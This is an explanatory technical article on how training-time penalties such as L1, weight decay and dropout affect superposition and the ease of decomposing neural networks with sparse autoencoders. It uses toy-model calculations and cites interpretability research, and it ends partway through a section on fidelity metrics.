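# Training-time regularization that makes neural networks easier to decompose into sparse features

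## Why anyone would train a model to be easier to decompose

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes on lists of numbers called activations. Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation vector for every token at every layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how the layers compute with them. Its researchers usually start with a model already trained to predict text and try to decompose its activations into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

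Training-time regularization does some of the work of decomposing a network during training. It keeps the architecture standard but adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes. Among networks that predict about as well, this term favours those that a later tool can take apart more cleanly. Researchers do this because finished models are hard to take apart.

### Three features in two dimensions

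A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The term is loosely defined. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and lean towards "a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular.

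With no more features than dimensions, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. Now take a layer with two dimensions and three features, and point the features 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). A later layer can read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two −0.5 readings are interference, and a ReLU, a nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero, removes them. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features come out at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

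The size of this problem depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features appears independently on 1% of tokens. Then exactly one is present on about 2.9% of tokens, and two or more on about 0.03%. The network can therefore represent three features in two dimensions, with errors on roughly one in a hundred of the tokens where any of them is present.

This arrangement, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.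 Layers in real networks have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition also makes it hard to understand a network by looking at its neurons one by one. In the picture above, the second coordinate goes up for feature 2 and down for feature 3, and the first responds to all three. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues see this as a safety problem. Someone who could list every feature of a model could start to argue that certain kinds of computation do not occur in it, but nobody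 can make such a list from polysemantic neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

Because each feature is rarely active, a network can store features in superposition with little interference, and it is possible to partly undo the superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that uses this rarity to recover the features. Researchers train one in four steps.

1. Run the finished model on a large body of text and record the activation vector x at one chosen layer, for every token.
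2. Encode it: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The vector f usually has many more entries than x, and each entry is a latent.
3. Decode it: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary.
4. Adjust both matrices and both biases to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ fᵢ, averaged over tokens.

The first part of that loss is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents, which stands in for L0, the average number of latents active per token. The goal is a low L0, but a count gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Raising α lowers L0 but worsens reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied α and found a smooth trade-off with no bend, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

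In the three-feature example, an encoder with rows d₁, d₂ and d₃ maps (1, 0) to the latents (1, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs (1, 0) exactly with an L0 of 1. With the L1 penalty, the loss for that token is (1 − f₁)² + αf₁, which at α = 0.1 is smallest at f₁ = 0.95, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength by 5%. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes variants that avoid this shrinkage, including the TopK SAE, which drops the L1 term and keeps only the K largest latents.

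An L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the latents any sparser. If every latent is halved and every dictionary direction is doubled in length, the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty drops by half. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the directions at unit length. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each latent by the length of its direction inside the penalty. A language model trained with a penalty on its own activations can often lower the penalty in the same way, by shrinking the activations and enlarging the weights applied to them.

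SAEs scale, but their reconstructions lose information. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. These SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest one, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of the small model Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

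A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use one to replace a densely active layer with a wider, sparsely active approximation, so that the transcoder's latents describe the layer's computation as well as its activations.

### Three strategies

*Toy Models of Superposition* groups the possible responses to superposition into three approaches: building models without it, decomposing models that have it, and changing models somewhat to make them easier to decompose.

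Decomposing a finished model has the large advantage that it cannot damage the model, but most of its difficulties also come from the model being finished. Training has already fixed how much the features overlap, and nobody knows in advance how many latents to look for. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that different training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are likely to produce different dictionaries, although it also proposes changes that make the SAE more stable. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) points out that a missing latent is hard to interpret. If an SAE has no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the SAE may have missed the feature or the model may never have had it, and the dictionary alone is not enough to tell which.

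Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. In the three-feature picture, a later neuron that reads feature 1 along d₁ has a weight of −0.5 from feature 2 only because the two directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) have come to regard such interference weights as a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general, as opposed to its behaviour on one example.

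The opposite strategy is to design the architecture so that features stay apart. The best-known early attempt is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the activation function in the transformer's feed-forward layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to one and gives the largest entries most of the total. Large entries therefore suppress small ones: (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A vector concentrated on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a vector spread over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The hope was that training would move features onto single neurons to escape the shrinkage.

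In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models. But SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. This probably gives back some of the gain in interpretability, because rescaling enlarges the spread-out vectors that SoLU had just shrunk. The team also found evidence that some features were now represented by small activations, where they are harder to find than before. SoLU is still useful evidence that a design choice can change how readable neurons are. It also shows that a model can become sparser in the activations people inspect without becoming sparser elsewhere.

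Bricken and colleagues raise a deeper objection to relying on sparsity, using a small calculation. In their example, a single neuron either fires or does not, and four equally likely features A, B, C and D, never present together, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the prediction is perfect a quarter of the time and a three-way guess otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the prediction is always a two-way guess, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, even though there is no superposition, since there is only one neuron. The team had also trained models so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. They concluded that the architectural route was "more fundamentally non-viable" for language models and turned to SAEs, whose squared-error loss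 does not reward this kind of mixing in the same way.

The argument is strong against full monosemanticity but much weaker against partial improvement, and work on architectures continued. Takahashi and colleagues made hidden states behave like the latents of a TopK SAE by keeping only the 64 largest values in every layer except the last two. In the larger 24-layer model, validation perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test with mostly four options, fell from 64% to 33%. These losses are larger than their description of them as modest suggests.

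Another line of work forces most of the weights to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that the circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in these models than in dense models of comparable loss. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

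### Adding a term to the loss

What remains is the middle course. The architecture stays as it is, an SAE or a similar tool still does the decomposing, and training minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + λ · penalty

The prediction loss is the usual cross-entropy on the next token, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. The penalty can act in several places:

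- **Neuron activations.** The penalty grows with the size or number of active neurons. The usual choice is the L1 norm, the mean absolute value over neurons, tokens and layers.
- **Correlations between neurons.** The penalty grows when two neurons tend to fire together or when their directions overlap.
- **SAE error.** SAEs train alongside the model, and their reconstruction and sparsity losses also send gradients into the model's own weights. Lai and Heimersheim do this in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*.
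- **Weights and their layout.** The penalty falls on the size of the weights, on connections between distant neurons once each neuron has a position, or on connections between groups of neurons.

Researchers can also apply a penalty after the model is trained. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that trains the SAE first, then adjusts the finished model with a small set of added weights so that it works better with the SAE.

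*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect that training can reduce superposition slightly with nearly no increase in prediction loss. A fully trained model has the amount of superposition, s\*, that minimizes its prediction loss, and the loss is nearly flat close to a minimum. Suppose that when the amount of superposition is s, the prediction loss is ½h(s − s\*)² above its minimum, where h is the curvature, and that training adds a penalty c·s with weight λ. Training then settles at s = s\* − λc/h. This lowers superposition by λc/h and raises the prediction loss by λ²c²/2h, so halving λ halves the reduction in superposition and cuts the increase in prediction loss to a quarter.

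This is little more than a reason to try small values of λ. The algebra applies at a minimum, and large training runs stop before they reach one. It also doesn't determine how much superposition the penalty can remove while barely raising the loss, and the amount could be too small to notice in a dictionary. Finally, it assumes that the penalty lowers superposition at all. A penalty on activations may only make neurons fire less often, and the four-feature example shows that this is not the same as lowering superposition.

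### Since 2023

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their SAEs with earlier attempts to impose sparsity during training, including L1 penalties on activations, pruning and SoLU. They said they worked after training instead because state-of-the-art models were difficult to train under such constraints, and the constraints did not always improve interpretability. They cited the SoLU work for the first point and a 2021 paper by Meister and colleagues for the second, though that paper studied sparse attention, which is quite different from a penalty on neurons.

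*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) added a mild L1 term to the cross-entropy loss of otherwise nearly standard models. It reports over 99% sparsity in the feed-forward activations with negligible effect on downstream performance, and speedups of up to about 20% in models with billions of parameters, using specially written GPU code. Some models are already very sparse, however. *BitSparse* (2026) measured about 93% zeros among the feed-forward activations of Nemotron-H, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and a squared ReLU. Anyone who reports high sparsity after penalising activations therefore needs to give the figure for the same model without the penalty.

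Both of those projects aimed to reduce computation, and neither result bears on the second reason, because a neuron that fires on one token in a hundred can still fire on two unrelated things. Lai and Heimersheim raise a similar concern about SAEs, that a regularized model could score better on sparsity and reconstruction by packing several features into each latent. They saw no sign of this in their small model, but because it could happen, judging whether a dictionary is better requires checking what the latents mean as well as how well they reconstruct. Any such penalty should then be judged by whether it improves the dictionary more than it degrades the model.

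## What weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties do in toy models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether a penalty has reduced the overlap between them. In a toy model, the experimenters choose the features, which makes the check easy. Toy models therefore give the cleanest evidence on three regularizers that engineers already use for other reasons. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights to the loss. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. An L1 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the total size of the network's activations.

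### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues start from n made-up features, which stand for the neurons of an imagined larger network in which every feature has a neuron to itself. Each feature xᵢ is present with probability p, and its strength is then uniform between 0 and 1. The toy network has to squeeze these n numbers through a hidden layer with only m dimensions and recover them on the other side:

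h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The same matrix writes the features into the hidden layer and reads them out. The bias b lets the network output a feature's average value when it doesn't store the feature, or subtract a little to cancel noise. The loss is the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by an importance Iᵢ and summed over features. After training, a column has length close to 1 if the network stores that feature and close to 0 if it doesn't.

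Superposition depends on the output ReLU. Without it, training roughly minimizes

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum rewards storing features and the second charges for interference between them. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network never gains by storing more than m features. With the ReLU, an overlap that produces a negative reading costs nothing when one feature is present alone.

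### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Suppose for now that every stored feature has a weight of length one. The network then has three options.

The toy model can store only feature 1, with W = (1, 0), and reconstruct it perfectly. Its best guess for feature 2 is then the feature's mean, p/2, and the mean squared error is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

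A toy ReLU model with one hidden dimension can store two features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and zero biases. The hidden value is then x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is present, at 0.8, the model outputs exactly 0.8 and 0. If feature 2 is also present, at 0.5, the hidden value is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each feature is off by 0.5. When both features are present, the total squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. If each feature is present independently with probability p, and its value is uniform on [0, 1] when present, then both are present with probability p² and the expected square of the smaller value is 1/6. The expected error is therefore p²/3.

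Finally, it can store nothing and pay the variance twice.

Sharing has the lower error than a dedicated feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7. Letting the biases adjust would favour sharing slightly more. These are the figures at p = 0.1:

| Option | Error | Mean size of the activation | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | 0.0617 | 0 | 0 |
| Store one feature | 0.0308 | 0.05 | 1 |
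| Store both, opposed | 0.0033 | 0.0933 | 2 |

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the density of the features and the importance of the second feature, with ten networks at each setting. The results largely matched the losses they had calculated for the three solutions with fixed weights. The best solution changes abruptly because the losses of two quite different solutions cross.

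An L1 penalty adds λ times the mean size of the activation to the loss. As λ rises, the network goes directly from sharing to storing nothing, because a dedicated feature is never the best choice. Storing nothing beats a dedicated feature once λ passes 0.617 and beats sharing once λ passes 0.625, while a dedicated feature beats sharing only once λ passes 0.0275/0.0433 ≈ 0.635.

Sharing removes 0.0583 of error for 0.0933 of activation, or 0.625 per unit of activation, compared with 0.617 for the dedicated feature. When both features are present, they partly cancel, which increases error but also reduces the penalized activation. The same algebra gives sharing the advantage at every density p below 1/3. For p between 1/3 and 4/7, a dedicated feature is better over a range of λ.

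Weight decay instead adds μ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Sharing beats a dedicated feature until μ = 0.0275, and a dedicated feature beats representing nothing until μ = 0.0308. Between those values a dedicated feature is the best option, which is what an interpretability researcher would want. But this window is only p²/3 wide, and it narrows relative to μ as features become rarer. At p = 0.01 its width is about 1% of μ.

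A real network's weights aren't restricted to length one, and letting them shrink under weight decay removes the window altogether. Any network that stores only feature 1, with weight √t where t is at most 1, can be replaced by one that stores both features, with weights √(t/2) and −√(t/2). The sum of squared weights is t in both networks. Without the output ReLU their errors would also be equal, because the features have the same variance and a linear network does equally well whichever direction it stores. The ReLU doesn't change the first network's outputs, which are never negative. In the second network it moves negative outputs to zero, which can only reduce the error because the true values are never negative. So for every dedicated solution there is a shared solution at least as good. At p = 0.1 sharing is strictly better until μ ≈ 0.0555. The two then tie until μ ≈ 0.0617, where all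 the weights reach zero.

Letting the weights shrink makes less difference under the L1 penalty. If both weights shrink together, sharing lasts until λ is about 0.68. The weights have fallen to roughly 0.82 by then, and above that value of λ both features disappear at once. A dedicated feature stops lowering the total loss at a λ of about 0.67, so it is still never the best choice.

The L1 result also depends on using the same matrix W to write and read features. With separate matrices, the network can avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the reading weights, as an SAE can when the length of its dictionary directions is unconstrained. A little weight decay discourages this by penalizing the larger weights, so the effective strength of an L1 penalty in an ordinary network depends on the weight decay used with it.

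### Spreading a feature over neurons

When a toy model has several hidden dimensions and no nonlinearity in the hidden layer, its outputs don't determine which neurons represent a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden space, by replacing W with OW for any rotation O, gives exactly the same outputs. Weight decay doesn't favor any rotation over another, because rotating leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Dropout and an L1 penalty on the activations do depend on the rotation, with the L1 penalty favoring features concentrated on few neurons and dropout favoring features spread across many.

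If a feature with strength 1 and a direction of length one is spread evenly over n neurons, each neuron has an activation of magnitude 1/√n. The L1 penalty is then n × 1/√n = √n, so it is four times as large for a feature on 16 neurons as for the same feature on a single neuron.

During training, dropout switches off each neuron with probability q and divides the remaining activations by 1 − q to preserve the average. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product with its direction, which sums n contributions of 1/n each when the feature is spread evenly over n neurons. Each contribution has variance q/((1 − q)n²), so the total has variance q/((1 − q)n). At q = 0.1, the variance is 0.111 for a feature on a single neuron, and the standard deviation is a third of the signal. Over 16 neurons, the variance falls to 0.007 and the standard deviation to about a twelfth of the signal. Under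 a squared-error loss, this variance equals the extra loss that dropout adds for the feature. Dropout therefore favours spreading each feature over many neurons, whereas L1 favours one neuron per feature.

With both an L1 activation penalty and dropout, the network should spread each feature over an intermediate number of neurons. When a feature is present, with uniformly distributed strength, and shared by n neurons, the two together add λ√n/2 + q/(3(1 − q)n) to the loss, where λ is the L1 coefficient and q is the dropout rate. With λ = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this sum is smallest at n = 6. Adding an activation penalty to a training recipe that already contains dropout therefore partly counteracts the dropout.

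The √n factor also helps explain why an L1 penalty can remove superposition in a larger toy model but not in the two-feature one. Elhage and colleagues report that adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss easily removes superposition, though at a higher loss. They interpret the penalty as removing features below some threshold of importance, especially features that don't line up with neurons. The two features in the smaller model were equally important, so the penalty did not favor one over the other. When importance varies, and ignoring interference, a feature on one neuron is worth storing if its importance exceeds λ/(2/3 − p/2). At p = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, that threshold is about 0.16, and it doubles to about 0.32 for a feature spread evenly over four neurons. The penalty removes the less important features until the rest fit without superposition.

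Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes it more like a transformer's neurons and encourages features to line up with neurons without any penalty. With ten features, five neurons and dense inputs, each stored feature had its own neuron. As features became rarer, more of the neurons became polysemantic. Once each feature was present on 4% of inputs or fewer, the ten features corresponded to the ten possible pairs of neurons. The ReLU therefore did not prevent features from sharing neurons when they were sparse enough, and language features are often far rarer than 4%.

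The evidence on dropout is mostly the calculation above, since none of the toy-model experiments described here varied the dropout rate. The closest result, from work by Lecomte and colleagues on wide layers, concerns other kinds of neural noise and may not carry over. If noise of equal variance is added to every neuron, the reading of a feature has the same variance however widely the feature is spread. Dropout noise is proportional to each neuron's activation, so spreading a feature lowers the variance of its reading. One could test the effect of dropout directly, with little compute, by training the ReLU hidden-layer model at several dropout rates and counting how many neurons each feature uses and how many features the network keeps.

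### Weight decay with a thousand features

The most thorough experiments on weight decay come from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used nearly the same toy model, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions. The frequency of the i-th feature was proportional to 1/i^α, with α between 0 and 2, so a larger α made some features much more common than others. On average, one feature was present at a time. They trained each network for 20,000 steps and varied the weight decay from −1 to 1. They added the negative values, which act as weight growth by pushing the length of each feature's direction towards one.

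To measure superposition, they counted the features whose direction had a length above one half. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the exact cutoff matters little. With strong weight growth (negative decay), the networks stored almost all 1,000 features. With large positive decay, the stored fraction fell to about the ratio of dimensions to features, as expected without superposition. Between these extremes, the networks changed smoothly with weight decay for every frequency distribution they tried.

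The mechanism here is the same as with L1 and unequal importance, although the result looks much better for weight decay than the two-feature example did. Weight decay penalizes the length of every stored feature's direction, and a rare feature reduces the loss too little to offset that penalty. The network therefore drops the rare features, which leaves more room for the common ones. Liu and colleagues confirmed this using the losses. Under positive weight decay, the loss closely matched the total frequency of the dropped features multiplied by 4/3 (the mean squared strength of a feature in their data). At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

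*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of model with equally important features. It distinguishes full representation, in which the network stores every feature, from an intermediate state called partial representation, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, but not all of them. A regularizer can move a network from full to partial representation while the remaining features still overlap heavily, so counting stored features isn't enough to show that they are cleanly separated.

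A different way to keep the accounts comes from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. Two opposed features in one dimension have ½ each, and three features 120 degrees apart in a plane have ⅔ each. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Training allocates capacity according to how much a small increase for each feature would lower the loss, and a feature may get a whole dimension, part of one or none. Scherlis and colleagues derived the optimal allocation exactly for a one-layer model with quadratic activations, which computes with its features, whereas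 the Elhage model only stores them. The resulting phase diagram agrees with the Elhage one in its main qualitative respects. A penalty can change which features get capacity but cannot create more, so giving one feature a whole dimension in a full layer means taking capacity from others.

It is less clear how far the weight-decay result carries over to language models. Liu and colleagues looked at the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. They found strong superposition in all four families, even though none of these models was trained with weight growth. They did not study the reason, but suggest that the cross-entropy loss or the large number of nearly perpendicular directions in wide models may matter. The decay strength that removed superposition in the toy model is not a guide to the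 strength a transformer would need. The output matrix is also only one part of a transformer, and tokens are a crude stand-in for features.

Because superposition lowered the loss, Liu and colleagues propose encouraging it, the opposite of what an interpretability researcher might hope for. They read the success of recent architectures that keep weights at unit length as a sign that this works. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that avoiding superposition may also slow training. Its toy student network learns to copy a teacher with 1,024 features, some more common than others. Without superposition, the loss fell as a power of training time that depended on the data. In one case the exponent was only 0.09, so ten times more training cut the loss by about a fifth. When a fixed random matrix compressed the features into 128 to 512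 dimensions, the exponent was close to 1 through the middle of training, whatever the data, so ten times more training cut the loss by about a factor of ten. The loss of these narrower students levelled off later, since they had less room. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the superposed students had a ReLU and a bias at the output and the others had neither, and Chen and colleagues note that the exponent of 1 appears only with both. Still, the result is a reason to compare loss curves over training, as well as final losses, when regularizing away superposition.

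### Polysemantic neurons in a layer with room to spare

In the cases so far, features shared dimensions because there were too few, but neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to initialization. Because a network starts with random weights, two features may by chance both have their largest weight on the same neuron. Training then strengthens the weights that are already large, and both features end up on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues derived this in simplified settings, in which an L1 penalty or neural noise pushes each feature towards a single neuron, and also observed it in trained networks.

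If each of n features is assigned to one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/2m, as in the birthday problem. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, that is about 128 pairs, even though there are two neurons per feature. Making the layer eight times wider would still leave about 16. In the toy model with a linear hidden layer, roughly half of these pairs should be able to persist, because the output ReLU can separate two features that share a neuron with opposite signs, while two with the same sign always interfere.

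The L1 penalty helps hold such pairs in place. Suppose features 1 and 2 sit on the same neuron with opposite signs, and feature 2 could turn towards an empty neuron by a small angle θ. Turning raises its L1 cost by about λpθ/2 but reduces interference by only about p²θ²/6. At small enough angles, any nonzero penalty therefore outweighs the reduction in interference. At p = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the feature has to turn by seven or eight degrees before the total loss starts to fall, so gradient descent would not turn it that far. Without the penalty, interference gradually pushes the pair apart.

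This argument holds only if the two features rarely appear together. In the simplest version of the setting studied by Lecomte and colleagues, they never do, so a collision with opposite signs does not increase the loss. If the features often co-occurred, interference would push much harder against collisions, and fewer should survive. How often features co-occur in a language model has to be measured, and it surely differs between pairs.

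Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that polysemanticity in a wide layer can be avoided without increasing the loss. They used 512 features, each present in one sample in 64, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed these features into 64 inputs, and the network had to recover all 512 through a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. The inputs were in superposition, but the layer had enough neurons to represent each feature separately. They measured each neuron's response to every feature presented alone, and called the neuron monosemantic if its largest response was more than 99.9% of the sum.

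Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low learning rates, most active neurons responded to many features. Jermyn and colleagues suspect, without much confidence, that these networks are in separate local minima of the loss, and that chance and the learning rate determine which one training reaches.

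In "Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models," the monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, so the researchers started the biases at about −1. Because this makes every neuron inactive and stops learning, they added a small weight decay on the biases alone, which let the neurons gradually become active, and turned it off for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. An ordinary L1 penalty of the right strength could make the networks about as monosemantic, at a similar or slightly higher loss, but too strong a penalty hurt task performance and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic.

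In one set of runs, every network kept 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs. When Jermyn and colleagues changed the number of inputs, the number of polysemantic neurons changed with it. These neurons help with the task by building a rough linear copy of the answer. On a second task, which asked for the absolute value of each feature, the negative starting bias was not enough by itself, and slower weight decay on the biases gave more monosemantic networks. Claims about whether weight decay helps or harms interpretability should therefore specify which parameters it acts on.

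Width mattered more than any of these settings. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic neurons, but the loss improved less with each added neuron once neurons outnumbered features. Networks that began with negative biases were slightly worse than the polysemantic ones at 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset the extra width by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss significantly.

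The L1 penalty thus preserves polysemantic neurons in one toy model and reduces them in another, probably because the tasks differ. When eight features arrive at a time through a noisy 64-dimensional input, it helps for each neuron to single out one feature and ignore the rest, and sparse activity makes that easier. This benefit is absent when features arrive one at a time.

### Which of the two a penalty can remove

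The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons alone are not evidence of superposition. Showing superposition requires recovering more features than the layer has dimensions. The distinction matters here because superposition and other causes of polysemanticity respond differently to regularization.

If a narrow layer stores ν features as unit vectors in m dimensions, with ν ≥ m, some pair must overlap by at least √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 0.095. No penalty, even one that acts on overlap directly, such as a decorrelation loss, can go below this minimum while keeping all 1,000 features at full length. Weight decay and L1 reduce this overlap by dropping features, which raises the loss.

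In a wide layer, separating features need not increase the loss. A penalty can sometimes help, and L1 is well suited to features that are merely spread over several neurons, but it can also lock in an accidental collision, where unrelated features share a neuron. In experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, the initial biases, learning rate and layer width had at least as much effect as a penalty, without adding a term to the loss.

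Neuron alignment matters less to someone who plans to fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) than to someone who reads neurons directly. An SAE learns directions, and it can reconstruct rotated activations exactly as well as the originals. If 16 features lie along 16 perpendicular directions that each spread over all 16 neurons, every neuron is polysemantic, but the feature directions don't overlap. Moving each feature onto its own neuron would make the neurons readable but would not improve the SAE's dictionary.

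The SAE does worse when overlapping features are present together. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified SAE, without biases or a sparsity penalty, fully recovers the true features when they are extremely sparse but generally fails to do so otherwise. In one of their examples, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation along their line is 0.2. The SAE gives latent 2 a value of 0.2 and latent 3 a value of 0, which reconstructs the activation perfectly with few latents active but gets the strengths of both features wrong.

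In the two-feature model, these errors occur on p/(2 − p) of the inputs with any feature present, which is about one in 19 at p = 0.1 and one in 199 at p = 0.01. Neither weight decay nor an L1 penalty changes how often the features occur in the data, so they can reduce the errors only by making the network store fewer features or arrange them so that features that often occur together do not overlap.

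## How to measure whether a trained model has become easier to decompose

The true features of an ordinary language model are unknown, so researchers evaluate a regularizer by comparing indirect scores between a model trained with the extra loss term and one trained without it. Each score can improve for reasons unrelated to the features becoming easier to find, and much of the work in a good experiment is ruling out those reasons.

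### The order of work

1. Train the plain and the regularized model from several random seeds each, on the same data.
2. Match them on prediction loss, for example by also training a plain model that is smaller or stops earlier, so that it predicts as badly as the regularized one.
3. Freeze every model and fit fresh dictionaries to it, all with the same width, training tokens and optimizer settings.
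4. Repeat the fit at several levels of sparsity. TopK SAEs make this simple, because the experimenter sets L0 directly.
5. Replace the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and plot the resulting loss against L0.
6. Test what the latents mean, with automated interpretability scores and with benchmarks that check whether a few latents pick out a known concept.

The dictionaries in step 3 have to be fresh, since a dictionary trained alongside the model may score well only because the two adapted to each other.

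The number of independent observations in this design is the number of trained models. Fitting ten dictionaries to one regularized model tells us a lot about that model but very little about the regularizer. If scores vary between training seeds with standard deviation s, an ordinary t-test at the 95% level needs a difference in mean score of about 4.3s with two models on each side, 2.3s with three and 1.5s with five. Two seeds per side are therefore of little use unless the effect is very large.

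### Three measures of fidelity

Explained variance compares the reconstruction x̂ with the activation x, relative to always guessing the mean activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The other two measures use the model's prediction loss in three conditions: L_model for the unmodified model, L_SAE with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations, and L_zero with the activations set to zero.

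cross-entropy increase = L_SAE − L_model

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

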